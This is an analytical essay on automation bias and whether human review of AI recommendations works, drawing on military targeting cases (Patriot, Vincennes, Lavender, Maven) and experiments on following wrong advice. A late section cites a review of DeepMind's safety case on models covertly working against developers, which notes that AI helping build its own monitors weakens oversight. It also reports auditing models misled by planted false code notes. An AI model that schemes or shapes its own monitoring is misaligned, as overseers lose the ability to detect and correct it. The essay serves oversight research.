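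The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating method was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 warnings would have been false. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Neither source reports how many false classifications crews stopped, so we can't calculate f.

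The board recommended more operator control, but it also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Too much caution could also have cost lives. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight, though there happened to be no more missiles to intercept.

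Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but by 2017 it hadn't lengthened their training much, and similar mistakes still happened in tests.

### Iran Air Flight 655

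On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the U.S. Navy's most advanced air defence system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

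| Time before the decision to fire | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 minutes | Climbing through 6,000 feet, with a transponder code that civil and military aircraft both use | A military code, and therefore an F-14 fighter |
| About 3 minutes | Climbing through 7,000 feet | An inbound F-14, though one officer suggested an airliner |
| Last 20 to 30 seconds | Climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots | Descending and speeding up towards the ship |

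Captain Will Rogers first heard that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of his two main guns had jammed. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings.

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but his code reader didn't follow it and kept picking up signals near the airport, which fighters also used. Another operator then labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large display, so a human mistake appeared alongside the radar data. That display couldn't show live altitude.

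Nobody has fully explained the reports that the aircraft was descending. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. Fogarty thought an operator might also have read out the falling distance as if it were altitude. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, blames a change of track number. Rogers asked about the airliner by its old number, which the system had reassigned to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, explores the same possibility. The crew reported a speed of 445 knots, which fits this explanation because the tapes show the Navy jet at 448 knots and the airliner at about 385.

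Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He blamed stress and lack of time, and found no negligence. Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, and pointed out that the officer who reported it could have checked the console in front of him. Admiral William Crowe doubted that it had been decisive, but wanted Aegis's displays redesigned to make crucial information easier to pick out.

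Vincennes is therefore not an example of operators following wrong advice from a machine, but the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, did defer to one. According to Cox, he judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. He assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture, so he didn't pass on his correct, independent assessment.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The Patriot and Vincennes crews had minutes at most to decide because they thought an attack was coming. Newer software nominates targets that may stay in place for weeks, and the time available for each decision depends largely on how many targets the software produces and how many people review them.

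In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that a program called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. They alleged that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although a check of several hundred cases had found about 10% of the program's results wrong. A second program, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to strike.

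The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. It had earlier said that the Gospel makes recommendations, and that the aim is for each recommendation to match a person's identification completely.

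The two accounts conflict on what analysts did, and neither came with records that outsiders could check. Some later reports do not separate allegation from fact. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, for example, gives the 10% error rate without mentioning the denial.

If the officers' account is right, reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person, and about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had bought his old phone, so f would be close to 1 for men. The military's account implies a much lower f, because an analyst who starts from the underlying intelligence might find such an error. Such a review would take far longer than 20 seconds, so records of review times would help show which account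 is closer to the truth.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American targeting aid is Maven. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon started it in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. It now combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence in one interface, which the company Palantir runs. It also classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike.

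On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified that target. A month into the war, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was investigating Maven's role.

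| Claim | Basis | Standing at the end of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The school was next to a naval base and had once been inside its perimeter | Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images | Documented |
| Planners used intelligence that predated the school | People briefed on preliminary findings, speaking to CNN | Not officially confirmed |
| Humans were to blame, not AI | Former military officials, speaking to Semafor | Not officially confirmed |
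| Maven selected the school | A question from members of Congress | Unknown |

The case matters for rating Maven even if people had entered the outdated record, because a reviewer who checks a target on the same map sees the same record. The school had its own website and was active on social media, so anyone with time to search could have checked independently.

The amount of time reviewers had is uncertain. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview that planning strikes on about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the work for twice as many in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, the 2003 planning took about 50 to 100 hours per target. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have had about five minutes per target. This is a sales claim, and it may understate human review, since others may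 have checked the targets later.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures count targets processed, not strikes. According to Newsmax, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the pace of the campaign against Iran at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

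| Targets to review each day | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 500 | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | 3 minutes |

Twenty-nine minutes might be enough to look for a school's website, but three probably wouldn't be. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. The military maintains that commanders always make the final call. Both accounts can be true, because a commander may make that call on a list nobody has checked closely. One targeter's story can't show how common this is, but Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised the same concern at a Washington hearing in September.

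There is also little public evidence about the accuracy of these aids. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The companion article, *Maven's dawn*, covers the software's early use in Somalia. A rise in civilian deaths after the military introduced Maven counts against claims that such aids have already proved safer, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could have changed at the same time.

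### Experiments on decisions to fire

Experiments can provide the comparison that wartime reporting lacks, although they use volunteers and simulated targets. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed people a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile. They could change their minds after a robot gave its opinion. Participants didn't know that the robot's advice was random.

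When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer about three-fifths of the time in the first experiment and two-thirds of the time in the second. f is higher than these rates because they cover only disagreements. Participants were right about 70% of the time on their own, so they would already agree with wrong advice in about 30% of cases. If they switch in three-fifths of the other 70%, f is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.72. Participants could consult only their memory of a briefly shown picture, which makes the task harder than reviewing a building on a map for half an hour, but perhaps not much harder than a 20-second review.

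Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had to identify aircraft, and some received a recommendation they believed came from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make new targeters more deferential to AI than no course would. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, so it is unclear how far this holds for trained officers.

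### Formal role and working role

Under the Pentagon's safety standard, Patriot would get a strict rating in either mode. When the crew has a minute to follow a drill, the software fits the semi-autonomous category fairly well, which gives it index 1 if people could die. Its rating in automatic mode would be at least as strict.

Software that nominates targets could get a much lower rating because its formal role is to give officers information for a decision, and nobody has to act at once. A programme could classify it as "influential" and give it index 3. The Navy engineers who treat category 3 as the minimum for such information would give it index 2.

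In practice, the software may be closer to commanding than to advising. If a targeter accepts a nomination in three minutes, using the same map that the software used, the strike goes ahead unless someone later objects. Category 2 seems right if later reviewers have their own information and time to use it. If they all rely on the same record, including a legal justification that a language model drafted from it, the software is close to autonomous. Either category gives index 1.

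| Aid | Category on its formal role | Category on its working role |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | 2 (index 1) | 2, or 1 with a poorly trained crew (index 1) |
| Patriot, automatic | 2 or 1 (index 1) | 1 (index 1) |
| Target nomination with hours of independent review | 4 or 3 (index 3 or 2) | The same |
| Target nomination with minutes of review on the same data | 4 or 3 (index 3 or 2) | 2 or 1 (index 1) |

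The last two rows could describe the same program in different weeks. The control categories reflect how quickly a hazard develops, but not how many recommendations each operator handles. A building doesn't move, so the software appears to leave plenty of time for checking, but a commander can remove that time by asking for more targets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military starts using a system. This is true of what the software lets a reviewer see, but the workload can change from one day to the next.

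Higher volume also multiplies the harm. Suppose 10% of nominations are wrong. With 500 nominations a day and an f of 0.3, reviewers approve 15 wrong targets a day. With 5,000 a day and an f of 0.8, they approve 400. Volume rises tenfold, while wrong approvals rise nearly 27-fold. Both values of f are invented, but the laboratory findings on workload suggest f would rise with volume.

### Mistakes without the software

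The main argument in favour of these aids is that people misidentify targets without them. In 2003, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew took for an enemy missile site. On Vincennes, the crew got the altitude wrong even though Aegis had it right. Janes reported that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Gettysburg also carries Aegis, so good equipment doesn't prevent such mistakes, though the first announcement left unclear whether the crew or a system was at fault.

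Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. Assuming soldiers never reject a correct identification and always correct the wrong ones they reject, Maven reduces their mistakes only if they accept less than 40% of its wrong identifications (f below 0.4, which is 16% divided by 40%). Participants in the experiments with random advice accepted well over 40% of the wrong advice. Current versions of Maven may be much more accurate, and if the error rate had fallen to 10%, the software would reduce mistakes even among soldiers who accepted every identification.

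A more accurate aid can still lead to more wrong strikes. A staff working by hand that approves 50 targets a day with a 16% error rate makes 8 mistakes a day. With software, it might approve 500 with a 5% error rate and make 25. Civilians near the targets would then face about three times as many mistaken strikes each day, though a commander could reply that the staff also approved 475 real targets instead of 42, which might shorten the war. Both cases would get the same rating on the Pentagon's severity scale, which grades the worst credible accident.

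## Whether the human check can be made reliable

In most experiments that measured how often people follow wrong advice, they followed between a quarter and four-fifths of it. Designers can change the screen, the workload and the procedure, all of which affect this rate. But to justify the Pentagon's two-step reduction, such changes would have to lower the follow rate f to about 0.01.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

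Cognitive forcing changes a procedure so that people have to think about a problem before they can accept an answer. For example, a nurse might have to work out the insulin dose and enter it before the program shows its own figure. If she has entered 2 and the program shows 20, she has a reason to look again. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

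*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an online test in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In some conditions people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing conditions they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

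| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice (f) | None | 64% | 48% |

Forcing prevented about a quarter of the errors of commission, raising accuracy by 19 percentage points on the meals where the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67%, compared with showing people its suggestion at once.

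At those rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the software is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If it were wrong 1% of the time, forcing would prevent about 0.2 mistakes per 100 decisions and cause about 5. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice. A developer could therefore lower f, claim a lower risk grade, and leave the whole system less accurate.

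People also rated the forcing versions as more complex. Those who most wanted to use the system did worst when it was wrong, so a hospital that chooses software by satisfaction scores may choose badly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reduced the burden by forcing a pause only when the person's trust in the AI was high, which improved both reliance and accuracy. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message for people with low trust did not stop them from rejecting good advice. To use this approach on a ward, the software would need some way to measure how much each nurse trusts it.

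Results in professional tasks are weaker. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays answered before seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 (9.6 for students). Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared advice shown during and after a person's own decision and concluded that no single timing suits every use.

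### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation can help an operator find an error, but it can also make the software look competent. *AI Watchdog* reports that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* explains this by how people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Someone can check a proposed route through a maze in seconds, although finding one might take minutes. A doctor checking a paragraph of reasoning about a rare disease may have to repeat most of the diagnosis. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations, which leave some of the work to the reader, reduced overreliance. But its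 tasks were also easy to check: finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar.

Designers can sometimes make checking easier. If the insulin program shows the blood sugar reading it used, the nurse can quickly compare it with the chart. That would catch a wrong reading, but not a bug that later shifts the decimal point in the dose, because the reading on the screen would be correct.

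A confidence score is meant to draw attention to doubtful advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists displaying uncertainty among the measures that had no effect. In the meal experiment, adding a line giving the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference. Even a good score can't help with errors the software makes with high confidence, and it may lead people to check those less. The trial with ChatGPT-5.1 is more encouraging, but it didn't test ratings alone.

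### Training, accountability and planted errors

Training and warnings cost little, and the EU's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias depends on them. But planted errors still misled the physicians in Qazi's study after a 20-hour course, and an operator can't tell from a general warning which recommendation is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced radiology training had a marked protective effect, but it tested only 20 residents and used written cases instead of images.

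Accountability has a mixed record. It made no significant difference to Mosier's pilots, and pay with feedback still left f at 0.58 in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused, and they point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. If a hospital disciplines nurses for wrong doses but gives them only 20 seconds for each one, the added accountability doesn't make them better able to check.

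Planted errors can measure vigilance. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could do the same with wrong doses, as long as the system stopped them before they reached a patient. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations, but does not measure how much they help. Staff who expect planted errors may watch more closely, but they may also reject more good advice. A hospital would therefore have to record both how many planted errors staff catch and how much good advice they reject.

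Any benefit may fade over time. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at watching for long periods when little happens. Using AI can also erode the skill needed to check it. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found signs of this risk in endoscopists after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. Having people decide before they see the AI's advice might slow the loss by keeping them in practice, but the extra work also gives managers a reason to drop this step.

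### A second reader or a second source

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the measures that help. A second reader takes another person's time and adds little if both readers share a screen, as the pairs in Skitka's study did.

A separate source, such as a second radar or a phone call to a ward, is the only one of these measures that reduces c, the share of errors that the operator can't see. It still needs a procedure that makes people use it. For example, the first officer of the Korean Air freighter had a correct display but said nothing.

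Some hospitals may use a language model as the second opinion. In the trial described in *From Tool to Teammate*, one group of physicians first worked with ordinary references, then pasted the case and their own answers into the model. This order keeps the model from influencing the doctor's initial judgement, but the model may lean towards the diagnosis she has typed. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the doctor's and the model's judgements separately before either has access to the other's, but offers this as an untested idea.

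### A second AI as the checker

An AI checker could replace a tired person and examine every recommendation without getting bored, but it may also rely too heavily on a tool. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool*, an October preprint, using language models that audit code. Such models often work from the notes of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

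Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations on 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Some vulnerable functions came with a false assurance, such as a note that line 12 checks a value when it doesn't. Some repaired functions came with a false alarm, a note that a check is missing when it is there. They compared these with true notes about the same operations.

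DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. The share fell by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms didn't significantly lower any model's accuracy, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the check that the note said was missing and found it. Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis in advance and repeated the comparison with seven new models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The effect varied, and the verdicts of one model that judged most functions vulnerable hardly changed.

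The models mostly failed to check the code. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao told it to check each claim against the code, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds. Their explanation is that being told something is missing prompts a search, while being told it is present ends one. The film readers in Alberdi's study behaved somewhat similarly when the software left a cancer unmarked.

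Instructions did not reliably help. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised its detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the note didn't help. It worked better to check each claim in a separate request and then show the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. This raised detection from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs, with no loss when the notes were true, but doubled the number of requests. For Alibaba's qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could be chance.

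The separate check could work because it had the code, which doesn't depend on the analyser's notes. A checker without such a reference can only test whether the advice is consistent with the record. If a clerk enters a patient's weight as 80 kilograms instead of 50, the dosing program recommends too much insulin. A second model that checks the calculation against the same record won't detect the error, even if a different company built it, so someone would have to weigh the patient.

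An AI checker that relies on the same record as the nurse therefore has the same weakness as a second approver at the same screen. The nurse may also check less because she sees that a second system found no problem.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a worse kind of dependence. The review concerns Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot covertly work against their developers. If AI helps write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI, the same error or hostile change can affect both the AI and the check on it.

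### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan (and is not the Green who spoke on defence AI), thinks laws have relied on the human check without testing it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that call for such a check. He argues that people can't do what these policies ask, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will review its output, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. In Hindi's *Green* (2025), a university news item, Green adds that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

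Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He suggests testing the oversight first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and monitoring the results after adoption. He considers cognitive forcing promising but doubts that training or explanations are enough.

One reply is that oversight works under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things the overseer needs: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A nurse who can withhold a dose but can't see how the program calculated it has the power to intervene but lacks some of the relevant facts. The list is useful for designers, but an agency could check off all four conditions without knowing how many wrong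 doses its nurses accept.

Gaube and colleagues reply that one person at a screen shouldn't have to catch everything. They add a layer of specialists who look for patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system, and another layer that enforces the rules. A pharmacist who compares a month of doses with blood sugar results could find the decimal error even if every nurse missed it. But some patients would already have had the wrong dose, so this layer reduces later accidents but doesn't lower f for the first ones.

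Defenders of the AI Act can also answer Green by pointing out that the Act requires human oversight in addition to risk management and testing. That is a good answer where the law adds a person to the other safeguards. It doesn't justify the advisory discount, which lets developers do less analysis because a person is involved.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms effectively is too broad, since a tenth of the judges in Angelova's study beat the algorithm when they overrode it. But his demand for evidence still stands despite the replies, and Gaube and colleagues accept that having overseers doesn't by itself guarantee less risk. They also warn that compliance is hard to test, because a regulator has to turn "effective" into something measurable. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case raises the same objection as Green, in a counter-case that the company's baseline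 of human oversight is "asserted, not demonstrated" and that human reviewers are unlikely to keep up as AI produces more work.

### What would earn the discount

A developer who wants the operator's check to count toward a lower risk rating should measure f on realistic errors. These should be errors the software made in testing, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred, including omissions and doses that are only slightly too high. If a test contains only absurd errors, such as a dose of 400 tablets, f will look far too low. The developer also has to record how often operators reject correct advice and what they do after rejecting wrong advice, since many of the radiologists in Spitzer's study replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

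The people in the test should be the ones who will use the software. Green's first stage with laypeople, or a simulation with cases written by a language model, is a cheap way to discard bad designs, but it can't provide the final figure. Results for the worst wards or shifts matter as well as the average, because a careful team can raise the average enough to hide a team that accepts all the software's advice.

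During the test, those users should work at their normal speed, with their usual number of cases and interruptions. If a company tests nurses with five minutes per dose and a hospital then gives them 30 seconds, the measured f no longer applies. The credit should therefore come with a limit on workload.

The lower the f a developer claims, the more errors the test must include. If operators catch all of 30 independent errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that f is below 0.1. To show with the same confidence that f is below 0.01, they would have to catch all of 300. If they accepted three of the 300, the upper limit on f would be about 0.026. Errors reviewed by the same few nurses aren't fully independent, so a real test would need more.

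The developer would then have to repeat the measurement once the software is in use. Planting errors would show what happens to wrong advice, which the comparison of doctors' notes in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* could not. In a hospital where nurses enter 2,000 doses a day, planting an error in the advice on one dose in 100 would give 300 tests in 15 days, but would make wrong advice much more common than usual, and so perhaps easier to catch. Planting an error in one in 1,000 would be more realistic, but the same number of tests would take 150 days.

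Another measurement of f should follow any new version of the software, new screen or heavier workload, since each can change it. If f rises above the rate the developer claimed, the software should lose its lower grade until the developer has done the analysis that the lower grade allowed it to skip.

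## How an advisory language model should be rated

Organisations often treat a language model's advice as low-risk because a person reads it first. The law sometimes supports this view. The FDA exempts some software if clinicians can review the basis of its advice, and Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts listed systems that don't materially influence a decision. The companies that sell the models also rely on a person reading the advice in their terms.

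### A person as the condition of use

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require users to check output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". They also prohibit using output about a person for medical, credit or other decisions with a legal or material impact on that person. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make companies solely responsible for evaluating output, again with human review "as appropriate", so the customer decides how much review is enough.

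OpenAI permits some otherwise banned uses if a person is involved. It bans the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note, quotes a similar ban on tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's "appropriate involvement". OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* applies the same condition to agents that make decisions about critical infrastructure or the safety components of products.

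On 8 October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new terms that take effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven areas, including medicine, credit and employment, in which a qualified person with the authority to change a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone relies on it. An earlier version, described in Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, applied such requirements only to output that consumers see, so a tool that advises a company's own staff may now have to meet more conditions.

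Anthropic's terms are still looser for equipment when the model only advises. If a model's output drives hardware that could injure someone, a controller that doesn't depend on the model must enforce limits such as the maximum dose, unless a qualified person reviews the commands first. A hospital that connected the insulin program to the pump would therefore need the independent limit, but a hospital where a nurse approved each dose would not, although medical device law might still require it. Anthropic makes no such exception for criminal justice, where customers may not use its models to "make or suggest" decisions such as arrests and sentences.

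A supplier can't watch its customers' staff at work, so its contract can reasonably make the customer responsible for checking the tool's output. But if the customer then gives the tool a low rating in its own risk register because a person checks the output, it is assuming, without evidence, that the check works. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends assessing the risk first, then choosing between a person who approves each decision and one who monitors and steps in when needed.

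### Advice that is dangerous because it is right

Developers grade some advice much more strictly in their frontier safety frameworks, which cover catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes regular evaluations for warning signs, and threat models that the company develops with outside experts. Under such a framework, a model can reach a high tier because it could help someone make a biological weapon, even though that person would do all the laboratory work.

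These tiers concern misuse, in which the user wants to cause harm and the advice is dangerous because it is correct. Automation bias involves a well-meaning user and wrong advice. A test of whether a model can explain how to grow a pathogen doesn't measure whether a nurse would notice the model's mistakes, and training the model to refuse weapons questions won't improve its advice on chest pain. The frameworks do show that developers can grade advice by what could happen if someone acts on it.

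### A test case from emergency calls

Suppose an ambulance service takes 100,000 emergency calls a year. A language model reads a live transcript of each call and recommends a priority, and a call-taker decides. The model is wrong in 2% of calls, or 2,000 a year. Call-takers would get 3% wrong without the model. When they use it, they override 1% of its correct recommendations.

| Arrangement | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong priorities a year |
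|---|---|---|---|
| No model | None | None | 3,000 |
| Model sets the priority itself | 2,000 | None | 2,000 |
| Model advises, f = 0.2 | 400 | 980 | 1,380 |
| Model advises, f = 0.5 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 |
| Model advises, f = 0.8 | 1,600 | 980 | 2,580 |

All these rates are invented, and the totals assume that call-takers who reject wrong advice choose the right priority. Advice beats no advice in every row, but at f = 0.8 the service would do better to let the model decide alone.

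Evidence is limited. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies. Two used language models, and two were randomised trials, which showed no consistent improvement.

In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied 1,245 occasions in two Swedish regions when several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. A risk model, though not a language model, marked the patient it rated most at risk, and dispatchers saw the mark in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The researchers counted a choice as right if the ambulance went first to the patient who later had the worst vital signs.

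Dispatchers were right 62.5% of the time without the mark and 68.3% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They would have been right 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the tool. Dispatchers who saw the mark followed it in 80.9% of cases, while those who couldn't see it made the same choice in 54.0%.

These figures give a rough estimate of f. In 100 cases, the tool was wrong about 28 times and dispatchers overrode it about 19 times. If there were always two patients and one was clearly sicker, each override either corrected an error or created one. Because the overrides lowered accuracy from 72% to 68%, they must have corrected about 8 errors and created 11 or 12. Dispatchers therefore followed about 20 of the 28 wrong recommendations, so f was about 0.7. Some cases involved more than two patients or a tie, so the true figure could differ.

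A coloured signal of the tool's confidence didn't help dispatchers decide when to follow its advice. The tool would have been right 78.5% of the time when it was confident and 67.4% when it wasn't, but dispatchers followed its advice about equally often in both cases.

The 2% error rate also doesn't show how the model trades off two kinds of mistake. If it rates a heart attack as minor, the patient may die. If it rates a sprained ankle as urgent, an ambulance is sent needlessly and may reach someone else late. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off on written medical cases in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies. Other models caught 94% to 100%, but sent 12% to 28% of the remaining patients to emergency care unnecessarily.

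Yamin and colleagues then told the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A sentence in the instructions can change how dangerous a tool is without any change to the model or its code, so a rating should specify the instructions as well as the model.

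### Four ways to grade it

Emergency services don't use the Pentagon's matrix, but it shows how much an advisory role lowers the rating. Assigning too low a priority can cause a death, so the harm counts as catastrophic. The table again assumes that each step of the criticality index represents a factor of ten.

| Policy | Index in the example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the discount | 3 | Nothing that happens in use |
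| Grade the effect if believed | 1 | Independent safeguards |
| Credit only a measured f | 1 at f = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 | 2 if f is at most 0.1, or 3 if it is at most 0.01 |
| Grade the role in practice | 3 or 2 with a real check, otherwise 1 | Staffing, call volume, screen design or a new model |

One option is to keep the discount. The developer then analyses the requirements and architecture and tests the tool in depth, as for any influential software that could kill. This costs little, and the developer knows the grade before starting work. The operator here also has better information than most, because she can hear the caller's breathing and ask another question, while the model has only a transcript. An ambulance service could reasonably argue that if she doesn't justify the discount, hardly any operator would.

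But the grade would be the same whether call-takers followed 400 wrong recommendations a year or 1,600. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", and an ambulance service handles the most calls when giving a call the wrong priority does the most damage.

The EU's AI Act lists software that sets priorities for emergency calls as high-risk, even if the software only advises. Anthropic's eleven areas also include "setting triage or waitlist priority".

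A regulator can grade an advisory tool by what would happen if the user believed a wrong output, as aviation does with misleading displays. Here, the regulator assumes that the call-taker believes the wrong priority and asks what happens to the patient. The tool gets index 1, so the developer must also analyse the detailed design and the code. Nobody has to predict human behaviour, and adding an approval button doesn't lower the grade. The developer also knows the strict grade before launch, without a user trial.

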